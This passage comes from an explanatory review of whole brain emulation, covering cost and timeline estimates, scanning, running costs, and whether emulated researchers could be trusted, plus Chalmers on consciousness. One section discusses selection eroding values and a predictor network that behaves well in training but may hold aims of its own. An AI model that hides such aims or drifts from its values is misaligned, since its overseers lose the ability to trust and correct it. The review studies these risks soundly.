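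The cost estimates are just as rough. The report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), puts the small-animal project in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons also estimates that mapping the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current prices, more than he expects the entire first human emulation to cost. Both estimates can be right only if mapping becomes much cheaper by the 2040s.

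His mouse forecast is still far more cautious than Eon's. A programme run by the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, around the time Eon hopes to have emulated the whole brain. Unless someone else maps the rest very quickly, Eon will have to guess most of the wiring.

Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so a team could take the wiring from one mouse, the activity from a second and the chemistry from a third. Uploading a person would require data from that person's brain alone. Schons considers this more speculative and doesn't give a date for it.

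## How soon uploading could follow advanced AI

If AGI arrives before the first upload, as now seems likely, the gap between them depends on how much AGI can speed up the remaining work. In his Asimov Press essay, Schons expects AI to make some steps much faster. But he doubts that these gains would multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, because much of the work is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. Many of the skills also take years of laboratory practice to learn.

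The most detailed estimate of the delay is in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo that also estimated how much emulation funding would speed up AI. LessWrong's index of posts on brain emulation lists its author as djbinder, who is almost certainly Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works on biosecurity for a large grantmaker. The forum profile of djbinder and the biography in Random Lives' *Damon Binder* describe the same career. Claude helped with the figures and wrote most of the appendices. The figures are rough estimates, and a few are wrong.

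Binder expects advanced AI to remove nearly all the delays that arise inside computers. Tracing neurons is the clearest example. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes. At that rate a whole brain would take

86 billion × 3.5 ≈ 300 billion hours

or about 150 million people working full time for a year. AGI could probably do almost all of this, as well as designing experiments and writing the functional model. It would make much less difference to how fast chemicals soak into tissue or how long a neuron takes to mature.

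### Scanning a human brain

Binder's scanning estimate starts from the experiment with 16-fold expansion of mouse cortex, which Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) reported in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*. At their speed of about 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours, one microscope running without a break would cover

0.001 × 8,770 / 6.5 ≈ 1.3 mm³ a year

since a year has about 8,770 hours. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million mm³, so it would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. In other words, 900,000 microscopes could finish it in a year.

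The team used a standard type of microscope. Binder points to a faster design that records 56 times as many voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second, which would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. So far the faster design works only at a resolution too coarse to trace every connection, and Binder assumes that someone can combine it with 16-fold expansion.

Another experiment suggests that the assumption is reasonable. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* describes how Wang and colleagues imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells, in ten days. They had expanded the tissue twofold in each dimension, from about 32 mm³ to 259 mm³. The images were too coarse to reconstruct some dendrites and synapses. If 4.5-fold expansion is enough, as the paper assumes, the tissue would take up about 11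 times as much space as it did at twofold expansion. At the same imaging speed, one microscope would then cover about 100 mm³ of original brain a year, and a human brain would take about 12,000 microscope-years.

Electron microscopes would be slower. Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain with them, although Binder writes that 20 of them did so in about four years. He scales those 80 microscope-years up to 190,000 for a human brain. His statement closely resembles the Wellcome Trust's 2023 projection, which works out at 100 microscope-years for a mouse and about 240,000 for a human. The imaging speeds in the memo give 80 to 160 microscope-years for a mouse, so his figure of 80 is about right for a planned scan.

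Binder puts the cost of a human scan at around $100 billion with electron microscopes and $4 billion with the faster light microscopes. His appendix on laboratory work contains two mistakes. He allows 6.5 hours to image each cubic millimetre, but Tavakoli and colleagues needed that long for a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Even with the faster optics, a cubic millimetre would take about 116 hours. He also gives the width of each expanded block as 16 centimetres instead of 16 millimetres, which overstates the volume of gel a thousandfold. Neither mistake affects the estimate of 16,000 microscope-years.

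The scan also has to be accurate. When two people traced 37 stretches of axon (a neuron's long output branch) through the images of Tavakoli and colleagues, they made one wrong turn in 880 micrometres. In a similar test they found 259 of 289 dendritic spines, the small outgrowths that receive many of a neuron's synapses. Better software might find some of the rest, but a scan that missed even a few per cent of a person's spines could lose many memories. The method also begins by pumping a special fixative through the animal's blood vessels, so it may not work on human brains already preserved in other ways.

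### Why plasticity may be harder than wiring

A scan records the brain at a single moment, but an emulation has to keep changing as the person would have changed. Neuroscientists can already describe fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. They understand plasticity less well, especially the slower changes, which depend more on gene activity and newly made proteins. These changes are also hard to measure because imaging a synapse in full detail destroys the tissue, so researchers can't look at the same synapse again the next day.

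Binder thinks a person's character would be sensitive to errors in the rules for plasticity. Antidepressants alter emotional responses, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair memory, and lack of sleep stops new memories from lasting. Yet people who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. He infers that an emulation with slightly wrong plasticity would speak coherently but slowly become less like the original person, much as if it had been taking a drug for years.

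This evidence is weaker than it looks because benzodiazepines change how neurons signal from moment to moment as well as how they learn. The same example could therefore mean that the fast rules have to be very accurate too.

To find the rules for plasticity, researchers would need many measurements of how a neuron of a known type, in a known state, changes some time after receiving a known input. They could grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, fix them at a chosen moment and examine the molecules inside. Binder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion.

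Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. Binder estimates that the human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron, so a million measurements would provide 1,000 to 10,000 for each type. Researchers have used about that many measurements to model a single signalling pathway inside a cell. A million therefore seems too few, unless the rules turn out to be simple.

AI could instead simulate the molecules in a small part of a neuron and derive the rules from the results. Bartol and colleagues did something like this in 2025 for one signalling pathway in a single dendritic spine. They followed about 1,000 molecules, and simulating ten seconds of activity took roughly 2,400 processor-core hours. Plasticity takes much longer and involves many more molecules, so Binder expects each useful simulation to cost between $20,000 and $2 million on graphics processors, while an experiment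 costs $30–100. Because a simulation shows every stage of the change, researchers might need only a tenth or a hundredth as many simulations as experiments, but experiments would still be cheaper today.

Advanced AI could reverse this. A better algorithm might reduce the computing power a simulation needs by a large factor, while a batch of neurons will still take one to three months to mature. Researchers would have to do most of this work only once, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules their neurons follow. But they would still need some real neurons to check the simulated rules.

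### From AGI to the first upload

Binder divides the work that would remain after AGI into three steps:

| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Build the functional model | 3–12 months | Two to four batches of neurons have to mature |
| Test it on a mouse | 2–4 months | Researchers scan at least one mouse brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with the animal's |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | The tissue needs chemical treatment, expansion, staining and imaging |

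The steps mostly have to happen in order. A mouse test means little until the functional model exists, and no sensible team would scan a person before the mouse test had succeeded. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that missed an important protein could not go back and record it. The times add up to between 7 and 20 months. Binder gives about six months as the best case, and says the work could easily take more than a year.

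Even in the best case, a scan would take 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing it in three months would require 64,000 microscopes. At today's prices of $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $11–16 billion. Factories now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. To keep to the schedule, someone would have to pay for tens of thousands of them before anyone knew whether the mouse test had worked.

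The schedule also leaves little room for failure. If each step had an even chance of working at the first attempt, all three would do so only one time in eight. Some tests also can't be sped up much. To find out whether an emulated mouse changes over six months as a living mouse does, researchers have to observe a living mouse for six months. Binder acknowledges that long-term behaviour is especially hard to check, and that a cautious team might want to test other species, such as monkeys, before a human.

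A bigger problem is that Binder counts these steps from the arrival of AGI but assumes that a superintelligence has already removed every obstacle except the physical ones. AGI only about as capable as good human scientists would make wrong guesses about the chemistry and have to wait for each experiment to correct them. If its successors improved slowly, the superintelligence that Binder's schedule relies on might be years away. In his summary, Binder is more cautious, writing that uploading could follow AGI by several years but probably not by several months. A delay of several years seems more likely than one year, which is closer to the minimum.

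### Whether a superintelligence could scan faster

Binder doubts that a superintelligence would invent a way of scanning that no human has thought of, although he admits that he hasn't tried very hard to think of alternatives. The information that distinguishes one person's brain from another's is spread through the whole brain, in structures about 15 nanometres across.

His argument is strongest for scanning a living person. Functional MRI, which tracks brain activity, is thousands of times too coarse, and light microscopes can't image deep enough into the brain. Any method would also have to get petabytes of data out of a living head without damaging it.

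There is more room for improvement with dead tissue. Binder estimates that a description of 170 trillion synapses, at about 100 bits each, would take up

170 trillion × 100 bits ≈ 2 petabytes

while the images of a human brain would take up about a million petabytes. Most of what the microscopes record is therefore redundant, and a better method might avoid recording it. One approach labels each neuron with its own DNA sequence, so that a sequencing machine can read out the connections. But viruses have to carry the labels into the neurons of a living brain, and the method has not yet produced a dense map of any whole brain.

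X-rays might help by imaging thick tissue without cutting it into thin sections. Bosch and colleagues have resolved details smaller than 40 nanometres this way, but only in samples tens of micrometres across, and imaging a human brain at their speed would take millions of years. In *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, Collins (2026) tried X-rays on expanded tissue. Expansion slows imaging because tissue expanded 16-fold in each dimension has about 4,100 times the volume. Collins could see cell bodies but not the neurons' thin branches, because the stain also stuck to too many other things.

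Even if scanning the human brain took no time, Binder's other two steps would still take 5 to 16 months. To upload someone within a few weeks, a superintelligence would also have to work out plasticity almost entirely by simulation, and get it right without much testing on animals.

### What an emulation would cost to run

Binder bases his estimate of running costs on a fairly detailed model from Zanichelli and colleagues. A computer that updated all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Nearly all of these would be wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second. A program that updated a synapse only when a spike reached it could run on 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second.

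The computer would still have to hold every synapse in memory, and this determines how many chips it needs. Binder's central case requires about 2 petabytes. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need about 25,000 of them, which Binder rounds to 20,000. His full range is 10,000 to 40,000. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the central figure comes to

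20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

Newer chips with 288 gigabytes would reduce the number to about 7,000, though each one costs more to rent.

The central case also assumes that engineers delete many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tried in a brain model of this kind. Without deletions, the emulation would need about 40,000 H100s and cost $80,000 an hour. Deleting synapses is especially risky in an upload, since some of the weak ones may hold memories.

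Binder doesn't expect emulations to run at more than about five times human speed. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and every chip has to finish one step before any chip can start the next. At five times human speed, each step would have to finish in 20 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip would handle 4.3 million neurons and spend about 11 microseconds calculating their activity, which leaves about 9 microseconds for synapses and for messages between chips. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, which is less time than the neuron calculations alone would take.

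Engineers could raise this limit by designing chips for the purpose, or by using more chips, at a higher price, so that each simulates fewer neurons. But even five times human speed may be hard to reach. The 2024 simulation at Fudan University ran far slower than real time, mainly because, according to Asimov Press, the processors kept waiting for one another's messages.

At $40,000 an hour, an emulation running at human speed would cost 200 times as much as the $200-an-hour senior professional in Binder's comparison. If it could run five times as fast for the same price, each hour of work would still cost 40 times as much. Running it for a year would cost about $350 million, while the copied lawyer in the earlier example paid $10,000 a year for her computer. Hanson's economy of cheap copies would therefore need much cheaper computing. If the price halved every three years, it would take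 about 23 years for a human-speed emulation to match the professional's $200 an hour. Better chips designed by AI could shorten that time, but they would also make AI cheaper.

AI labour already costs far less than an emulation's labour would. Binder calculates that a current language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours and cost over $100,000. This comparison is crude because it counts only the words in the finished memo and ignores any difference in quality. A fairer comparison is with the AI models that the same 20,000 H100s could run. According to Binder, they could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model, or about 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips per copy.

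Emulations would also be scarce. AI 2027, a forecast, projects that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Together, these chips could run about 2,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run about 20.

Some estimates of the brain's computing power are much lower. AI Impacts found published figures ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ calculations per second. Its own comparison, based on how quickly computers pass information between their parts, gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Binder cites a central estimate of 10¹⁵ from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, and Drexler's estimate is lower still. Eight to fifteen H100 GPUs could do 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

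But Carlsmith and Drexler estimated how much computing it takes to do what the brain does by any method. An upload has to store the details of one person's synapses, which fill the memory of thousands of chips even if the calculations are easy. So if the low estimates are right, they improve the prospects for AI built from scratch more than for emulation.

Engineers might instead train a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation, a technique called distillation. Binder thinks they could do this fairly cheaply if the network only had to predict the next few seconds of someone's behaviour. To capture how a person's beliefs change over years, they might first have to run the full emulation for years, at $350 million a year. The smaller network would also be a simulation of the person rather than an emulation.

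### If governments halted AI development

Uploading could still come first if AI stopped advancing or if emulation received enough money. Binder accepts that emulation would arrive much sooner if it received the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that now go to AI, but he doesn't expect anyone to spend that much on it before AGI. He considers a global halt to AI development the most plausible situation in which emulations would matter for the arrival of superintelligence, because otherwise AI would already be cheaper and more capable by the time the first emulation ran.

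The effect of a halt depends on when it begins. If governments stopped AI development just before AGI, researchers would have to finish emulation with the AI they already had. Schons's earliest date for a generic human emulation is the late 2040s, so a halt that began now would have to last for more than 20 years, and probably longer for an upload. If the agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it would last 25 years would be

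0.95²⁵ ≈ 28%

With a 10% chance each year, it would be 7%. Governments might also enforce the halt by restricting large clusters of AI chips, and an emulation would need such a cluster.

Binder considers a halt that begins after AI has become powerful enough to make uploading possible within about a year. The order of AGI and uploading would then stay the same, but emulations could arrive before AI developers went any further. He asks what $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would achieve in that case. The money would make a difference only if it brought emulation forward by Δ months and the halt would otherwise have collapsed during those months. If emulation takes T months and the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the probability of this is roughly

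V ≈ h · Δ · e^(−hT)

It is highest when h = 1/T, meaning the halt lasts on average as long as emulation takes. A weaker halt would probably end too early for the money to help, and a stronger one would probably last long enough without the money.

Binder puts Δ at only 0.3 months, or about nine days, because AGI would quickly replace most earlier work. If AGI is five years away, for example, he expects the whole field to spend $250 million by then and save one month, with an extra $100 million accounting for about 30% of the gain. With T at 12 months, the highest possible value is

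0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

He lowers this to 0.3%, since the halt is unlikely to be exactly that fragile. He then allows a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all (he doubts that people could trust them more than AI) and a 10% chance that governments could agree on a halt. Finally, he assumes that emulations arriving in time would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by ten percentage points:

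0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

So $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million. Binder expects $1 billion to save only half a month, so ten times as much money would achieve less than twice as much. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and a field that small could not quickly spend $1 billion well.

The chances of 10% are guesses, and the result changes in proportion to each of them. The estimate of nine days matters more, because it applies only if AGI arrives and takes over the research. Suppose instead that governments halted AI before AGI, that emulation was 25 years away, and that $100 million brought it forward by two years. The highest possible value would then be

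24 / (2.718 × 300) ≈ 2.9%

or about three times Binder's figure. The two years are invented, but $100 million is several times what the field now spends in a year, and in this case no AGI would arrive to make the work obsolete.

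## Whether emulations could improve themselves and keep human values

People who want to use emulations to make AI safer hope that a trusted person, once uploaded, could do a great deal of difficult research and remain trustworthy. There are four ways to get more work out of an emulation: run it faster, make more copies, keep only the copies that perform best, or edit the emulated brain. Selection and editing can change the emulation's values, while speed and copying don't, at least at first.

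### Faster researchers and more of them

*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman, 2008) describes how uploading might start an intelligence explosion. A billion-dollar emulation project could employ thousands of scientists and engineers, who would gain expertise as they worked. Once its emulations ran faster than people, the project could upload those engineers and have them improve the software they ran on.

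Hanson predicted that builders would soon cut the cost of emulations by several factors of ten, then find further savings much harder. A thousandfold cut would lower Binder's estimate from $40,000 an hour to $40, well below the $200 he allows for a senior professional. But his estimate already leaves out the calculations for idle synapses, so it includes some of the easy savings.

Cheaper emulations mean more researchers, but research doesn't speed up in proportion. Suppose, for illustration, that a problem would take one person 115 years. Of these, 100 are work that colleagues could share, 10 are thinking in which each step depends on the last, and 5 are waiting for experiments. With N researchers who think s times as fast as a human, the time in years is

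T = 100 / (N · s) + 10 / s + 5

| Researchers | Years to solve the problem |
|---|---|
| 1,000 biological humans | 15.1 |
| 1,000 emulations at 5 times human speed | 7.0 |
| 1 million emulations at 5 times human speed | 7.0 |
| 1,000 emulations at 1,000 times human speed | 5.0 |

Extra copies shorten only the shared work, which a thousand people would finish in about five weeks anyway. Running the emulations faster shortens both the shared work and the sequential thinking, but in the formula neither copies nor speed shortens the experiments.

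The formula overstates how much copies would add, because researchers often duplicate one another's efforts. Some models of AI progress allow for this by raising the number of researchers to the power 0.7, so that 1,000 people do the work of about 126. Copies of one person might do worse still, since they would tend to have the same ideas.

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten. Fast emulations could partly avoid this problem, because 1,000 of them running at ten times human speed would each do ten years of thinking in one year. At Binder's limit of about five times human speed, the same thinking would take two years, plus any time spent waiting for results.

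AI built from scratch would probably supply far more labour than emulations. The forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts with 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which adds up to 900,000 years of thinking per calendar year. The 2,000 emulations that could run on all the AI chips projected for the end of 2026 would do at most 10,000 years of thinking in the same time. Developers could also improve AI a great deal without building more chips, a possibility that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines. An emulation has less room for such gains because its software must keep storing one person's synapses.

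More labour may not speed up progress for long in either case. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by David Thorstad gives the example of computer chips, whose capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put in vastly more money and labour. A growing population of emulated researchers might similarly only keep progress at its usual pace.

### The software-limited singularity

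The number of copies that can start work at once depends on how cheap computing is when the first emulation runs. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considered the same problem for AI. Several researchers had argued that human-level AI would follow within about two decades of cheap computers with the brain's processing power, and so before 2060. But Sandberg pointed out that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable rise in machine intelligence. The missing software might take much longer to develop than the hardware.

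A long delay would make the start more abrupt. Suppose that the price of computing halves every two years. If the software is ready as soon as a project can afford to run one human-level AI, the project begins with one. If the software takes another 20 years, the same budget will run

2¹⁰ = 1,024

copies on the first day. Sandberg calls this spare capacity a hardware overhang. He concluded that people who expect AI software to be easy should expect an early and fairly gradual singularity, while people who expect it to be hard should expect a late and sudden one.

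He suggested that more work on scanning and neuroscience might bring emulation early enough to avoid the sudden kind. But if neuroscience stalled while computers improved, emulations would have an overhang too. He also thought emulation research could do good by giving AI developers ideas, because AI would then arrive while computing was still scarce. Benson-Tilsen's view is nearly the opposite.

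By Binder's figures, a single emulation finished in the next few years would need about 20,000 chips, so there would be no overhang and the emulation could hardly start a sudden explosion. An explosion might be possible if the first emulation arrived after several more decades of cheaper computing.

### Why a perfect copy is not a better brain

Better scanning and modelling can improve an emulation only until it matches the original person. Chalmers therefore doubts that emulation is an extendible method, though he thinks emulated researchers could help find one, perhaps by experimenting on emulated brains.

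He also considers the objection that human brains are at a local maximum, where no small change would make them more intelligent and any better design is too different to reach easily. He finds this implausible. People differ considerably in ability, so some differences between brains clearly help, though this is less encouraging for anyone trying to improve on the most able person alive.

Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that a change in one place can disrupt many others. She still thinks people could improve it by trial and error, as evolution did, and then copy any successful version onto every available computer.

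Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how experimenters could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. They could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make them more productive.

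A simple model suggests how much such a search could improve an emulation. Suppose the edited copies' abilities follow a bell curve, with an average two standard deviations below the original. The best of 1,000 copies would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above that average, and so 1.2 above the original. The best of a million would be about 2.9 above the original. Making a thousand times as many damaged copies would therefore add only 1.7 standard deviations, and only if the test measured ability perfectly.

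It would also be very expensive at first. At $40,000 an hour for each copy, running 1,000 copies for a month would cost about $29 billion, so such experiments would be impractical until computing became much cheaper.

Shulman also describes a way to get more work from an emulation without editing it. Its owner could save it regularly, find the moment when it was most alert and productive, and start a new copy from that moment for every short task. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. It wouldn't make the emulation more intelligent than it already was at its best.

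### How selection could change values

An argument on LessWrong combines this kind of selection with an intelligence explosion. If people can run an evolutionary search on emulated brains, the improved emulations can run the next search, and so on. But nobody understands brains well enough to select for intelligence alone. Each search would keep the copies that score best on a test, whatever else has changed in them. If concern for other people distracted copies from their work, for example, the search might gradually remove that concern.

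The emulations might eventually become intelligent enough to improve themselves without changing their values any further. The danger is that their values will already have changed too much by then. Suppose that each round has a 95% chance of leaving the important values intact. The chance that they survive 10 rounds is about 60%, and the chance that they survive 49 rounds is

0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 8%

At a 10% gain in capability per round, 49 rounds is what a hundredfold increase would take.

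One way to reduce the danger is to leave a long time between rounds, so that each improved generation can work out a safer way to make the next. Another is to stop after a modest gain and have the improved emulations design safe AI from scratch. Either plan fails if a competitor keeps selecting, which is the reason given in the LessWrong argument for strict regulation of emulation technology, or a monopoly over it.

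Cautious people would also be less likely to take part. Early scans would destroy the brain and might not work, so the first volunteers could be unusually willing to take risks. Anyone who then ran the search on themselves would have to tolerate making many psychologically damaged copies. The outcome could even be worse than extinction, since human brains already have a capacity for malice that the search might strengthen.

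Competition could change emulations' values even if nobody deliberately searched for new ones. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) argues that natural selection operates on thinking beings at every scale, and that they most need a consistent system of rewards directed towards survival. If he is right, emulations able to edit their own rewards would be under pressure to keep the drive to survive, even at the expense of their other values.

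### Superorganisms

Mass copying and testing would be easier if the copies didn't mind being deleted. Shulman thinks some people would accept deletion for a cause, much as soldiers accept the risk of death. He uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. If wages barely cover the cost of hardware, as Hanson predicts, even a modest productivity advantage would let such a group outbid emulations that care mainly about themselves.

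A superorganism could also keep its values stable by letting each copy work only briefly, then replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved file. A government could staff its army, police and civil service this way, even with one official for every resident. Shulman points out that these officials could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

Superorganisms could also enforce treaties. Two hostile countries could send copies of their own officials to serve on joint inspection teams and allow only short, public messages out. The countries could regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that neither would have to fear the inspectors carrying military secrets home. Shulman hopes such methods could prevent a race in which everyone makes reckless changes to their emulations.

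His example from war is less reassuring. In it, a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. That would deter people who want to live, but a superorganism could accept the loss and make new copies on captured or newly built computers.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values take a lot of effort to maintain and are often unnecessary. Families and firms share values to some extent, but nations do so much less and still cooperate through property rights, contracts and trade. An emulation could even agree, before being copied, that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson conceded that groups of copies might be somewhat larger than today's organisations, but saw no reason to expect one of them to run the world.

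He also pointed out that copies assigned to different tasks would learn different things, and there might be no easy way to merge their learning into one mind. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants trustworthy researchers, because a copy that restarts every week keeps its original values by forgetting everything it learned that week, including its research. It could leave notes for the next copy, but much of a scientist's skill is hard to write down. Shulman suggests saving a new version once a copy has learned what a task requires. But its values may have changed as it learned, so someone would have to test its loyalty again each time.

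### The case for trusting an emulation

An accurate emulation starts with a person's values, whereas developers must instil values in AI built from scratch and may fail. Salamon, whose talk presents joint work with Shulman, thinks getting emulations first would probably improve the chances of a good outcome. She doesn't expect a world of emulations to last, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones. The benefit would be extra time to prepare.

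Her example is the atomic bomb, which the United States built four years before any other country. If a project had a similar lead in emulation and could run its researchers a thousand times as fast as humans, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to work on safety. At Binder's limit of five times human speed, they would have 20 years, which would still be valuable. But the lead lasts only as long as competitors have neither emulations nor AGI.

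Salamon adds that computers would seem slower to fast emulations, which would make it easier for them to keep track of the AI programs they were testing. The slowness would also make experiments tedious. To a researcher thinking a thousand times as fast as a human, a month-long training run would seem to last 83 years.

A 2025 LessWrong post goes further, suggesting that an AI smarter than a person may fully share that person's values only if it is built around an emulation of them. Its author expects to get on well with an emulated copy, because both would still want to protect the same family and prevent the same disasters. The author admits that some people's emulations would be less loyal to their originals, and that even a loyal one would gradually become a different person.

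The post proposes training a neural network to predict what one person will do, instead of scanning a brain. At first the network would receive recent recordings of the person's brain activity, which would make prediction easier. But it might learn only to detect decisions the person had already made. The trainers would therefore give it older and older recordings, so it would have to learn how the person reaches decisions.

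Yudkowsky has raised a difficulty for such plans. A program can imitate someone by producing one plausible action, but to predict them it has to judge how likely every possible action is. The best predictor might therefore be a mind more intelligent than the person, perhaps with aims of its own. The post's author hopes that the brain recordings would make prediction easy enough to avoid this, but accepts that a network that behaves like the person in training may not in unfamiliar situations. Until someone shows that its internal processes match the person's, the network is a simulation, and its good behaviour is weak evidence that it has the person's values.

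The author also expects this method to need more computing power than ordinary AI of the same ability. Unless governments paused the more dangerous kinds of AI, the imitated people would have to find a safe way to improve themselves while competing with those AIs.

### What could go wrong with trusted people

Emulation might alter even a well-chosen volunteer's mind. Binder suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for plasticity could be effectively drunk or insane. The volunteer's good record would then be a poor guide to the emulation's behavior.

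Isolation could do harm too. At five times human speed, an hour's conversation with a biological human would take five hours of the emulation's time. It could pause between replies, but it would then give up its extra speed. The project could run other emulations to keep it company, but on Binder's figures, ten different people would need about ten times as many chips as one, because each emulation has to keep its own synapses in memory. This contradicts a reply on LessWrong, which said that a computer able to run one emulation at ten times human speed could instead run ten at human speed.

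The owners of the hardware could also abuse their power, for example by mistreating emulations on a private server without anyone finding out. The emulations might also gain a great deal of power, and many people who behaved well without power have begun to behave badly after gaining it.

Supporters of emulation usually answer that a project should upload many different people, so that the others could restrain anyone who turned dangerous. This would help if they went wrong independently. If each of ten people had a 10% chance of becoming dangerous, the chance that at least six would do so is about 1 in 7,000. But ten copies of one trusted person may all go wrong together, which makes the chance closer to 1 in 10. A shared fault in the emulation software could also affect everyone, however carefully the project chose its volunteers.

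Heavily modified minds might outcompete faithful emulations. A rival who didn't care whether a mind still resembled a human could build one that holds a million items in working memory, while a person holds about seven. Defenders of emulation reply that governments could ban reckless editing of emulations, or that the first emulations could use their head start to set the rules. Both replies depend on political control that would also make AI built from scratch safer.

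Binder doubts that even a perfect emulation would be more trustworthy than AI. He expects researchers to see more of what happens inside language models than inside emulations, and to have put far more effort into designing and testing the models. Making someone much more intelligent would change the brain far more than a drug does, and he thinks the effects would probably be harder to interpret than changes to a system engineers had designed.

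He also rejects the more modest idea of studying an emulation as a working example of human values. Language models have already learned a lot about those values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. That seems right for most questions, although an interview can't show what someone would conclude after a century of reflection. An emulation could in principle reflect for that long, but at five times human speed it would take 20 years.

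The argument about inspection is less convincing for an unedited emulation. Researchers could read the state of every simulated neuron and, as Salamon and Shulman point out, restart the same person from the same moment to test them repeatedly. They might not understand all the numbers, but that is also true of language models. They would also know a great deal about how people normally behave. This seemed a clear advantage in 2010, because nobody knew what the first AGI would be like, but it is smaller now that developers have years of experience with language models.

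Binder's argument is much stronger once engineers start editing emulations. Knowledge of ordinary people is a poor guide to a mind far more capable than any of them, and an edited brain would still be as tangled as the original. People therefore have most reason to trust unedited emulations, but these can outdo a human researcher only through speed and numbers, and the first ones would have little of either.

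## Whether an emulation would be conscious and the same person

An emulation could behave exactly like the person it copies and still not be conscious. Philosophers usually call something conscious if there is something it is like to be it, as there is something it is like to have a headache. Even a conscious emulation might be a new person with someone else's memories.

Whether an emulation is conscious and whether it is the person who was scanned affect different rights. If it is conscious, people can wrong it by making it suffer, and perhaps by switching it off. If it is also the same person, it can claim that person's house, savings and marriage. A conscious emulation that wasn't the same person would have a strong claim not to be hurt, but no obvious claim to the original's property or marriage.

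Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, uses an imaginary twin to show that a copy of you could be conscious without being the same person. The twin matches you molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed you and spared the twin, you would still be dead.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the best-known argument that an emulation would be conscious. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) The argument concerns a brain's functional organisation, which consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and on input. Functional organisation doesn't depend on what the parts are made of.

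Chalmers begins by supposing that he is wrong, and that a silicon brain could have the same functional organisation as a human one but no experiences. He then imagines surgeons replacing one of a person's neurons with a chip that receives the same signals and sends the same responses. They replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly, and carry on until no neurons are left. The person's behaviour never changes, because each chip does exactly what its neuron did. There are three possibilities for the person's consciousness:

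1. It vanishes suddenly. Replacing a single neuron would then end all experience, or a whole field of it such as vision, and surgeons could switch it on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature has such a jump.
2. It fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe sees pale pink where he used to see bright red, and his throbbing headache has become a twinge. But he still praises the bright colours, complains about the headache and believes what he says. He reasons as well as ever, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
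3. It remains. Chalmers finds this much more plausible than a rational person being as badly mistaken as Joe, so he concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious too.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a different kind of fading, in which the patient realises that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that the patient's horror would be a new mental state, and that no change in his brain could have produced it, because the remaining neurons work as they did before.

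Chalmers uses another thought experiment to argue that the silicon brain's experiences would also be of the same kind as the person's. Suppose it saw blue where the person saw red. Somewhere in the series there would be two brains that differed in no more than a tenth of their parts but had noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could give one person both versions of the differing part, one made of neurons and one of silicon, with a switch between them. Each flip would change the colour the person saw when looking at an apple, yet the person would never notice, which Chalmers finds implausible.

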